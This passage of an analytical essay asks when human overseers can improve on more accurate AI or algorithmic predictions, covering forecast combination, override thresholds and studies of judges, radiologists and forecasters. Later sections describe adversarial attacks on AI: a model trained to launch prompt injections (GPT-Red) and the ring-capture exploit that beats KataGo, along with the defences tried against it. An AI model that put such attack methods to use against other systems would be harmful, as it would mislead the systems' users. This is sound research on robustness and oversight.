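A weaker forecast therefore helps only in some cases. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than the prices on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Over 1,610 forecasts, its mean squared error was 0.126 and the market's was 0.111, but a combination of the two was more accurate than either. So these market prices contained errors that a less accurate forecaster could help correct.

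In another study, from 2026, the market was the weaker forecaster and added almost nothing. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* compared markets on American influenza with FluSight, which combines the forecasts of many disease models. By squared error, the best combination of the two gave the market no weight. By another measure of accuracy, it gave the market 18% of the weight, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

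An overseer may not even need their own forecast to improve a predictor's. Liu and Vasnev noticed that the combined airline forecasts tended to miss in the same direction for several months in a row. They corrected each forecast by adding half of the previous month's error. In March, for example, the forecast was 21 too low, so they raised April's by 10.5, which cut its error from 20 to 9.5. Over the year, this reduced the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a larger improvement than Bates and Granger got from combining the forecasts.

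### Testing whether the human adds anything

Relative epistemic efficiency, the condition that a person can't predict the direction of a predictor's errors, implies a weight of zero. Write X for the true value, P for the AI's forecast and H for the human's. If nothing the human knows predicts the AI's error, X − P, then the disagreement between them, H − P, doesn't predict it either. The average product of the error and the disagreement must therefore be zero:

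E[(X − P)(H − P)] = a² − ρah = 0.

The middle expression is the numerator of the formula for the best weight, so the weight is zero and ρ equals a ÷ h. This happens, for example, when the human's forecast is the AI's forecast plus random noise. In the table, a human who added noise with a variance of 3 would have a squared error of 4, and the correlation would be 0.5.

The reverse doesn't hold, because a weight of zero can hide useful knowledge. Suppose a doctor's disagreements with an AI point the right way for children and the wrong way for adults, and the two effects cancel out. The best overall weight is zero, but the doctor could still improve the AI's forecasts for children. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, found that human judgement can improve an algorithm's predictions in cases that researchers can identify in advance, even when the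 algorithm is better on average.

Economists have a test for whether one forecast adds anything to another. In the terminology of Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998), in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*, a forecast encompasses another if it deserves all the weight. One version of the test, which Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, describe, fits this line to past cases:

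X − P = c + b(H − P) + u.

The constant c measures any steady bias, such as the weather model's extra degree, and u is the part of the error that the line doesn't explain. The slope b estimates the best weight to give the human's forecast. If b is reliably above zero, the human's disagreements with the AI contain information that the AI's forecasts lack. For yes-or-no events, P and H are probabilities, and X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

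A fund manager's gross alpha measures something similar. If a manager buys shares in proportion to how underpriced they seem, the average profit above normal returns, before costs, is proportional to the average of (X − P)(H − P). So when a group of funds has a gross alpha near zero, their managers' opinions seem to deserve no weight, although by Sharpe's arithmetic, their average would tend towards zero anyway.

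Testing an overseer can be much faster than testing a fund manager. With typical errors of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.2, the slope's expected t-statistic reaches 2 after about 43 independent cases, while the fund manager in the earlier example needed 64 years. An overseer who checks dozens of answers a day could produce enough data within a week, but someone would have to find out the right answers, which can be slow or expensive.

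Harvey and colleagues found that the standard test can be misleading when errors don't follow a bell curve, and they discuss alternatives that work better. This matters for an AI whose predictions are nearly always close but occasionally far off, because a few cases could then determine the slope.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) presents a related test and applies it to check whether emergency doctors use valuable information that a risk score for patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding lacks. The doctors could do this even if the score were more accurate overall.

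### When to override a yes-or-no answer

Some answers can't be adjusted partway toward the overseer's own. A bank either grants a loan or refuses it, so an overseer who disagrees with the AI must either override its answer or let it stand.

Let q be the probability that the AI is wrong in this case, given everything the overseer knows, including the AI's answer. Leaving a wrong answer in place costs M, and overriding a right one costs F. The expected cost of leaving the answer is qM, and the expected cost of overriding it is (1 − q)F. Overriding is better when

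q > F ÷ (F + M).

If missing an AI's error does as much harm as overriding a correct prediction, the overseer should override only when the AI is more likely wrong than right. If a missed error does nine times as much harm, the overseer should override whenever the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

An overseer should start from how often the AI is wrong. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the odds that it is wrong are 1 to 19 before the overseer looks at the case. Evidence multiplies those odds by how many times more likely it is to appear when the AI is wrong than when it is right, so the AI is probably wrong only if that number is above 19.

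Suppose the AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. The overseer notices a warning sign in 40 of those 50 cases, but also in 95 of the 950 cases where the AI is right. The sign is eight times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong, but overriding the AI every time the sign appears would fix 40 answers and spoil 95, raising the number of mistakes from 50 to 105.

If a missed error does nine times as much harm as a mistaken override, the same overrides are worth making. They reduce the total harm from 450 units, for the 50 errors, to 185 units, of which 90 come from the ten remaining errors and 95 from the 95 mistaken overrides. The AI is wrong in about 30% of the cases with a warning sign, and overriding it is now worthwhile if that figure is above 10%, rather than the 50% required when both mistakes are equally harmful.

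An overseer can use the warning sign to correct the AI's confidence even when the sign doesn't justify overriding the answer. Suppose the AI gives 95% confidence to every answer. An overseer could lower that to 70% where the sign appears and raise it to 99% elsewhere. The mean squared error of these probabilities would fall by about 20%, even though the overseer changed no answers.

Overriding an AI becomes harder to justify as the AI improves. If it errs only 1% of the time, the overseer's evidence has to be more than 99 times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right. If missing an error is nine times as bad as overriding a correct answer, the threshold falls to 11 times. An overseer who keeps overriding on the same quality of evidence may therefore start to do harm once the AI becomes more accurate.

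### The No Free Lunch theorem

These calculations assume that the overseer knows how often the warning sign appears when the AI is right and when it is wrong. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows what happens without such knowledge.

In this setting, a human and an AI each give a probability that the answer to a question is yes. Both are calibrated, so when either gives a probability of 70%, the answer is yes 70% of the time. A fixed rule uses only these two probabilities, with no randomness, to answer yes or no, and its score is the share of questions it answers correctly. Nobody knows how the two sets of probabilities relate to each other and to the truth. The theorem also covers larger groups of predictors.

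Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if, on any set of questions, it is at least as accurate as the less accurate predictor. This is a low standard, since the rule doesn't have to improve on either predictor. They prove that every reliable rule always follows the same predictor, except when the other is completely certain. Averaging the two probabilities and following the more confident predictor both fail this standard.

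A small example, built like their proof, shows how averaging can fail. The human and the AI answer 64 questions. In each row of the table, the AI gives the lower probability in half of the cases, and the human does in the other half.

| The two probabilities of "yes" | Questions | Right answer | Answer from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 90% | 6 | No | Yes |
| 40% and 100% | 4 | Yes | Yes |
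| 90% and 100% | 54 | Yes | Yes |

Both parties are calibrated. For example, the AI gives yes a 90% probability in 30 cases, and the answer is yes in 27 of them. If each party answers yes whenever its probability is above 50%, each makes five mistakes. Averaging their probabilities produces six mistakes, and so does following whichever party is more confident.

Calibration doesn't help here because it measures each party's record separately. In this example, one party's 90% forecasts are right nine times out of ten overall but always wrong when the other party says 40%. The overseer needs to know how often they are right when they disagree with the AI.

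A record of both parties' predictions and the outcomes would solve the problem. Someone who had seen enough of these questions would notice that the answer is always no when one party says 40% and the other says 90%, and a rule that used this pattern would make no mistakes. The theorem therefore allows overseers to improve on an AI if they learn from past cases in which both gave an opinion and the right answer became known. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) similarly finds that whoever divides cases between a human and a model needs to be calibrated well enough to tell where each is the better predictor.

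The theorem also allows an overseer to step in when they are certain. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the main responsibility and asking the other to fix only obvious mistakes. But the guarantee applies only if the overseer is calibrated, which requires that they are never wrong when they say 100%. If they are occasionally wrong, the theorem doesn't guarantee that their overrides will help.

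Combining opinions can also be safe when their errors are independent. If three people are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. Peng and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee that a human's errors will be independent of an AI's.

The result of averaging depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error, the average of two probability forecasts is never worse than the less accurate one. This guarantee helps little when someone is overseeing a much stronger predictor. In the earlier table of squared errors, simple averages always did better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone.

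Combining two opinions can improve a prediction even when their relationship is only partly known. Byun and Wilder study a person who adds an AI's opinion to their own without knowing exactly how good the AI is. The person can guarantee an improvement if the AI's opinion has a known minimum relationship with the truth and the two sets of errors aren't positively correlated. A positive correlation shrinks the guaranteed gain and, beyond a certain point, removes it. The same mathematics applies when the AI's record is known and the human's ability is uncertain.

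For yes-or-no decisions, Byun and Wilder propose keeping the original answer unless even a pessimistic estimate of the evidence favours changing it. An overseer who did this would miss some useful overrides, but the overrides they made would be guaranteed not to make the AI's decisions worse on average.

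## What happens when experts override a more accurate algorithm?

Most experts make decisions worse when they override a more accurate algorithm. Among bail judges in one American city, about nine in ten did worse than a simple risk score, and the rest did better. Overrides have helped mainly when experts knew relevant facts the algorithm lacked and could tell them from irrelevant details.

### Formulas and broken legs

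The psychologist Paul Meehl started this line of research with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. It reviewed about 20 studies comparing experts with simple formulas at tasks such as predicting whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts did clearly better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis.

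Meehl also described a case in which the expert should override the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. The broken leg is decisive but so rare that nobody would have built it into the formula.

Experts therefore need to recognise real exceptions, such as a broken leg, without imagining others. Most of the early studies can't show whether experts do this, because the experts and the formulas made their predictions separately. To find out, researchers have to observe experts who see an algorithm's answer and can change it.

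### Judges who overrule a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, they may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

An algorithm adds up points for facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges, then recommends release or detention. Sixty-two judges decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. They overrode the algorithm in 18% of all cases and in more than half of the cases where it recommended detention.

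It is hard to tell whether these overrides helped, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Judges also differ in how strict they are. A judge who releases only the safest defendants will see little misconduct, even without special insight. Angelova and colleagues dealt with both problems in three steps.

1. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so all the judges faced similar defendants. Among defendants below a given risk score, some judges released nearly everyone. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. This estimated how much misconduct there would have been if everyone below that score had gone home, which is what the algorithm would have achieved with that score as its cut-off.
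2. They repeated this for many cut-offs and compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who was merely stricter than the algorithm would match it exactly. Only a judge who ranked defendants differently could do better or worse.
3. They adjusted the results for luck, since each judge had a limited number of cases.

The algorithm recommended releasing about 84% of defendants, and the estimated misconduct rate for that group was 13.8%. A judge who also released 84% but saw a misconduct rate of 16% among them would be 2.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm.

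On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 points. On average, the judges raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 points. About 69% would have done better by releasing the same number of defendants at random, with a standard error of 14 points. Angelova and colleagues reported the same 90% in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025.

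Among the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, the rate would have been an estimated 14.7%. The judges therefore seem to have detained people who were safer than average. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, about 14.7 cases per 100 defendants instead of 13.2, because more people would have been free to commit it.

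The researchers also weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, in case the judges were pursuing some other goal, such as preventing the most serious crimes. By this measure, 91% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. When the researchers grouped defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of the judges did worse in every group.

### What the better judges did differently

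The records were too noisy to show exactly which judges were in the best 10%, so Angelova and colleagues studied good judges using a looser "high-skill" group. It included every judge with more than a 10% chance of being better than the algorithm. On average, this group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points higher.

The high-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and they did so for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. The two groups of judges also had similar years of experience, politics and legal training. Police work was the only background that clearly mattered, with former officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

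The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm ignored. Judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that also covered matters such as homelessness, mental illness and the defendant's address. The researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, so the extra information seems to have helped them, while the other judges did worse than the model of theirs.

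The less skilled judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact did much to predict risk. They gave too little weight to warnings from court staff, which were more informative. They also overreacted to unrelated cases. After a hearing for someone who faced a new charge of serious violence while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the more skilled judges' rate barely changed.

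Better prediction may not explain all of the high-skill judges' advantage. They more often ordered supervision or set conditions about drugs and alcohol, while the other judges more often set monetary conditions. If supervision prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it can beat the algorithm without predicting misconduct any better.

### Judges compared with fund managers

Most judges and most fund managers fail to beat their benchmark, but skill is spread differently in the two groups. Fama and French estimate that about half of fund managers have some skill before expenses. Only one judge in ten beat the algorithm. The average manager tends to stay close to the market before costs because of Sharpe's arithmetic, but nothing similar limits how badly judges can do as a group.

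Judges' skill also seems to last longer than fund managers'. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. After correcting for noise, they found a correlation of 0.64 between judges' performance in the two halves. A judge who was 1 point worse than the algorithm in the first half was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second. Carhart's winning funds lost most of their lead within a year. One likely reason for the difference is that successful funds attract new money, which makes the manager's job harder, and judges don't face this problem.

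Some judges could predict the risk score's errors, so it was not efficient relative to every judge. But the score was weak by current standards. When the researchers compared the judges with a machine-learning program that used the same inputs, the share who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%. That change is within the margin of error, but we would expect fewer people to beat a better system.

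### Hiring managers who make exceptions

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar problem at 15 companies that hire people for simple service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The companies wanted workers to stay because they gave new hires weeks of paid training, and the typical worker left after 99 days. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it.

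The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. They then divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each color. Hiring the yellow applicant over the two remaining greens counts as two exceptions. Hiring both yellows over all three greens would have counted as six, so the manager's exception rate is one-third. The average rate was 22%.

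Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. Workers stayed in the job for about 6% less time when their manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something important that the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

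Some of these exceptions may not have been overrides. The data didn't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have ignored the test. The researchers found similar results when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

They also compared the exceptions with applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicant, a difference that could be due to chance. Those passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer. This comparison leaves out applicants whom the managers never hired, who may have been worse.

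The researchers checked whether managers had accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers. They had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people.

The study compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, so it doesn't show that those who made few should have made none. Managers may have had some useful information but acted on their impressions too often.

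### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

An expert can also waste a good AI's advice without rejecting it. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. The radiologists estimated the probability of each condition using the X-ray and either an AI's estimate, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. Measured against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

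Radiologists who saw the AI's estimates moved about 18% closer to them, but they became no more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85 alone and 0.88 when its answers were statistically combined with the radiologists'.

Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes that explain why the radiologists didn't achieve this gain. First, they gave the AI too little weight. This alone would not have made them less accurate, because moving an assessment in the right direction, but not far enough, still brings it closer to the truth.

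The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and raises the estimate to 30%. The AI also says 30%, because of the same shadow. Two independent pieces of evidence this strong would justify an estimate of 62%, but the AI has added nothing new, so the right answer is still 30%. With the weights that the researchers estimated for real radiologists, this one would give the AI too little weight but still raise the estimate to about 40%, making it less accurate.

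This fits the results, in which the AI's advice helped when it gave a confident prediction that a patient didn't have a condition, and hurt when its prediction was uncertain. The two effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers calculated that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either the AI or a radiologist who hasn't seen its answer.

### Which changes to sales forecasts helped

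Companies often let staff adjust computer forecasts, so their records show which kinds of changes help. In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) collected about 66,000 sales forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. At each company, software predicted a product's sales from its past sales, and staff could change the forecast after meeting to discuss matters such as promotions. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, and the retailer changed about 10%.

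Experts usually improved a forecast when they lowered it and made it worse when they raised it. Lowering forecasts reduced the manufacturers' average error from 47% of actual sales to 27%, and the retailer's from 41% to 29%. Raising them increased the manufacturers' average error from 29% to 40%, and the retailer's from 32% to 65%.

The table shows how often each kind of change occurred and, in brackets, how many percentage points it added to the average error. Negative numbers are improvements.

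| Change to the forecast | Right direction, too small | Right direction, too large | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 34% (−16) | 32% (+8) | 34% (+44) |
| Manufacturers, downward | 47% (−47) | 25% (−15) | 28% (+11) |
| Retailer, upward | 17% (−17) | 32% (+29) | 51% (+54) |
| Retailer, downward | 46% (−36) | 33% (−1) | 21% (+18) |

About half of the retailer's upward changes to its forecasts went in the wrong direction, and many of the others went too far. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism, since people who plan a promotion tend to expect it to work. Cutting a forecast went against that optimism, so staff may have done it only when they had good evidence.

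Larger changes were more likely to go in the right direction. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, 74% of the larger half did so, compared with 55% of the smaller half. For downward changes, the figures were 79% and 63%. The retailer's small upward changes went in the right direction only 36% of the time. Someone who makes a large change probably has a specific reason, while many small changes may be little more than tinkering. Fildes and Goodwin (2007) studied four supply-chain companies and concluded in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that staff adjusted forecasts too often.

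Average percentage errors exaggerate the harm from upward changes, because a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of actual sales, while one that is too high can miss by any amount. The median error is less sensitive to extreme misses. The manufacturers' upward changes reduced it slightly, from 20% to 18%, but the retailer's upward changes still doubled it.

The retailer's software was also a weak benchmark, since repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than either the software or the adjusted forecasts. Staff may have noticed that the software was unreliable without knowing how to correct it.

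### A hundred experiments with people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision.

The researchers compared each combination of a person and an AI with whichever of the two did better alone. They divided the difference by the standard deviation of performance so that they could compare different tasks. On average, the combinations did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which would be 2.3 points on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Matching the better of the two is a demanding standard, partly because luck helps whichever comes out ahead. Compared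 with people alone, the combinations did better by 0.64 standard deviations.

When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding people reduced its performance by 0.54.

One of the experiments used the same design for two tasks, and combining people with the AI gave lower accuracy than the AI alone in the first task and higher accuracy in the second. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

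All of these experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and tested much weaker systems than today's, so the average of −0.23 may be out of date. As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and human involvement did harm on tasks of that kind.

The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that reported them. A typical participant saw about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

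The combinations did better in those conditions, averaging +0.12 compared with −0.17 elsewhere, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI explained its answers. The average was then +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may help people only if they can see when a persuasive one turns out to be wrong.

This evidence is tentative because only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations, and none of the papers compared people who received feedback with similar people who didn't. Berger and colleagues also examined three studies with data on individual cases and found that participants learned to agree more with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. That would improve their results, but it isn't the same as learning to find the AI's mistakes.

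### When overrides helped

Experts did best when they had relevant information that the system lacked, such as a patient's history or a defendant's mental health. But having the information wasn't enough, since all the bail judges received the same kind of report and most used it badly.

Whether the expert has a specific reason for the change also seems to matter. The sales staff's large downward changes went in the right direction about four times in five, while their small upward changes did little better than guessing, or worse. A low override rate is a less reliable sign of good judgement. Hiring managers who made fewer exceptions got better results, but the best judges overrode their algorithm as often as the others did.

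Feedback may help people learn which of their reasons are good. The hiring managers rarely got it, because they generally didn't supervise the people they hired. The sales staff could see their errors within weeks but often repeated them. At the manufacturers, when staff had just changed a forecast in the wrong direction and then raised the next one, they were wrong again 43% of the time.

It is hard to predict who will use an AI well. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of their data that found neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit from it. They also cite 2026 research in which the radiologists who gained most had a more realistic idea of their own accuracy.

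## Where does the comparison between a market and an AI break down?

A market differs from an AI in several ways, and most of the differences help overseers. A correct insight about an AI stays useful after other people learn of it, and an AI has no crowd of traders competing to remove its errors. Other differences make oversight harder, because overseers may wait years to learn whether they were right, and they have to judge an AI's aims as well as its answers. These differences weaken step 4 of the argument, which says that a strong enough AI relates to its overseers as market prices relate to fund managers.

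### Insights that keep their value

When a fund manager finds an underpriced share, buying it pushes up the price until the opportunity is gone. But a farmer who knows that a weather model's forecasts are a degree too warm can subtract that degree every morning for years, because the correction doesn't change the model.

An overseer's insight also keeps its value when other people use it. If a pricing error offers a total profit of $1 million and 1,000 traders spot it, they make an average of $1,000 each. But if 1,000 farmers in the valley learn about the extra degree, each gets the whole improvement. By Sharpe's arithmetic, active investors can beat the market only at one another's expense, while all overseers could improve their systems in the same year.

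If an overseer finds an error in an AI and the developer fixes it in the next version, knowing about the error is no longer useful to the overseer, but the people who rely on the AI still benefit from the fix. A fund manager's trades can also correct a price, but the fund's investors earn nothing extra from the more accurate price.

Defenders of the argument can answer that these differences don't give overseers any insight into the AI's errors. If overseers can't predict those errors, it doesn't matter how long a correct prediction would stay useful. Sharpe's arithmetic doesn't limit overseers' losses either, so as a group they can do much worse than fund managers as well as much better.

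### Nobody trades against an AI's mistakes

Prices are hard to beat because people make money by correcting them. *If Anyone Builds It* describes traders racing to act on new information milliseconds before anyone else. Nobody can profit this way from correcting a wrong answer that an AI gives a doctor or an engineer.

Arbital gives an example of what happens without that incentive. A company's share price often jumps when the company corrects a mistake that many investors had recognised for years, such as keeping a bad chief executive. The investors could trade the shares, but they couldn't profit from correcting the mistake, so it lasted. In this respect, an AI's answers resemble a company's decisions more than its share price.

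No traders profit from correcting an AI's errors, so an AI is more likely than a market to have errors that people can predict. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model of a market, the errors that remain are roughly those that would cost more to find than traders could earn by correcting them. Nothing similar links an AI's errors to the cost of finding them. It might make serious mistakes that an expert could find in an afternoon, or it might make none worth looking for.

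Developers can try to build the missing rivals themselves. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training one language model to attack others with prompt injections, text meant to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. Each time the attacker discovered a strategy, the defending models learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. The defenders' resistance to attacks outside the training set rose almost continuously, and defenders that faced a trained attacker ended up the most robust.

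Training an AI against an attacker that is rewarded for finding its failures is the best evidence that an AI can have something like a market's pressure to remove errors. But the attacker learns only from failures that the training process can detect, such as a model obeying an injected instruction. It is much harder to reward an attacker for finding bad medical or scientific advice when nobody knows the right answer.

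### A lower bar for success

A fund manager can beat the benchmark before fees and still trail it after them, but a person overseeing an AI with equally modest skill may be well worth employing.

Suppose each review costs $20 and each wrong answer does $10,000 of harm. Reviews break even if the overseer fixes one more error than they introduce for every 500 cases reviewed.

Fund managers and AI overseers both have to cover their costs, but they differ partly in who keeps the gain from their work. In Berk and Green's model, investors add money to a good fund until the manager's fees absorb everything the manager's skill earns. An overseer's pay doesn't automatically rise to match the harm they prevent, so most of the benefit can go to the people who use the AI.

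This advantage shrinks as AI improves, because an overseer can't fix more errors than the AI makes. At the same prices, even a perfect reviewer who checks every answer loses money once the AI is wrong in fewer than one in 500 cases. A reviewer who changes some correct answers to wrong ones starts losing money at a higher AI error rate. Checking only the answers most likely to be wrong would help only if the overseer can identify them.

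### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

An AI can perform far better on average than any person and still make errors that a person can predict. One example is in Go, a board game in which two players place stones and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a program that learned mostly by playing against itself, is much stronger than the best human players.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program just to beat the Go program KataGo. This attacker played a fixed copy of KataGo repeatedly and learned which of its own moves led to wins. The first version beat KataGo when KataGo was set to choose moves without looking ahead, by tricking it into passing too early. The researchers then blocked that trick and trained another attacker.

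The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of games against KataGo at a setting well above human level. When KataGo searched 10 million positions before each move, which would take more than an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker played Go badly enough that human amateurs could beat it.

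People could also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically any human or machine.

KataGo remains very strong in ordinary games. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, but only with a head start of two stones. Go insiders had thought that winning even one game would be a success, according to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). By contrast, an expert who knew one trick could give KataGo a head start and still win, although the two matches used different settings and versions of the program.

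KataGo also estimates its own chance of winning. In games against the attacker, that estimate typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the attacker captured the ring, often until the move before. A spectator who knew that the attacker won 97% of these games would put KataGo's chance at about 3%. The spectator could therefore predict the direction and approximate size of KataGo's error, which relative epistemic efficiency rules out.

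KataGo shows that a program can play superhuman Go without being efficient, at least if "efficient" means that no human can find its mistakes. A commenter defending the concept of efficiency on Arbital claims that this is impossible in chess.

The example gives less reason to think that overseers will find such errors easily. David Wu, who created KataGo, had noticed some years earlier that Go programs misjudged these rings, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness. Their attacking program needed about 14% as much computing power to train as KataGo had, and people then learned the strategy from it.

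The value of knowing about a blind spot also depends on who chooses the cases. If the blind spot affects one in 10,000 ordinary cases, an overseer who corrects the predictor every time it comes up removes at most one error per 10,000 cases, but an opponent who knows about it can try to trigger it in every case.

### What later defences achieved

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions that contained rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that used a little search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same version at a stronger setting.

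Wu, writing as lightvector in the online discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, said the training had helped only partly. An improved version handled rings better when capture was a few moves away, but a player who made the capture inevitable much earlier could probably still win.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of alternately training KataGo and an attacker. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type had caused the problem. They trained new attackers against each defence.

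| Program | Games won by a newly trained attacker | Search steps per move by the program |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence against rings | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on ring positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo in May 2024, with more of this training | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| New program with a vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

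The defences increased the compute needed for a successful attack, and they worked well against attacks the programs had already faced. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier attackers. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended program, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps per move, but only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096. A more successful attacker used 26% as much training compute as the defended program.

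In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues built a network that alternates layers suited to local patterns with layers suited to the whole board. It reduced the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24% in 24 games recorded with the original attacker. That is a real improvement, but it is weak evidence of how the network would handle new attacks, which defeated the earlier defences.

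### Would a more capable system find the error itself?

The best reply to the Go example is that a capable enough system would find any error a human can describe. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "what flaws you see yourself, it may also see." KataGo only plays Go and can't read an explanation of the ring trick. A more general AI could read the research, recognise the danger and change its play.

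In the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, a supposedly brilliant AI tries to destroy humanity by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. When asked in December 2024 whether the villain could have used more effective methods, OpenAI's GPT-4o immediately listed many. A system that can see what is wrong with such a plan is unlikely to lose to somebody who spots an obvious flaw in it.

This is a good reply to people who expect to outwit a hostile AI with a simple trick, but a weaker one to an overseer, because being able to see an error doesn't mean having looked for it. GPT-4o found the better plans after someone asked for them, and the fund managers in Akepanidtaworn's study sold shares well mainly when an earnings announcement made them look closely.

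Suppose an engineer tells an AI that its bridge design ignores the weight of snow, and the AI agrees and fixes it. The engineer has improved the design, even if the AI understands bridges far better. Step 5, the claim that overseers' corrections don't help, holds only if the AI has already considered everything the overseer might point out.

Arbital acknowledges that an efficient system must also always be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that humans use. KataGo failed to do this even in Go, the one game it plays. Tseng and colleagues note that amateurs easily learn to recognise rings of stones, while KataGo kept misjudging them after training on many examples.

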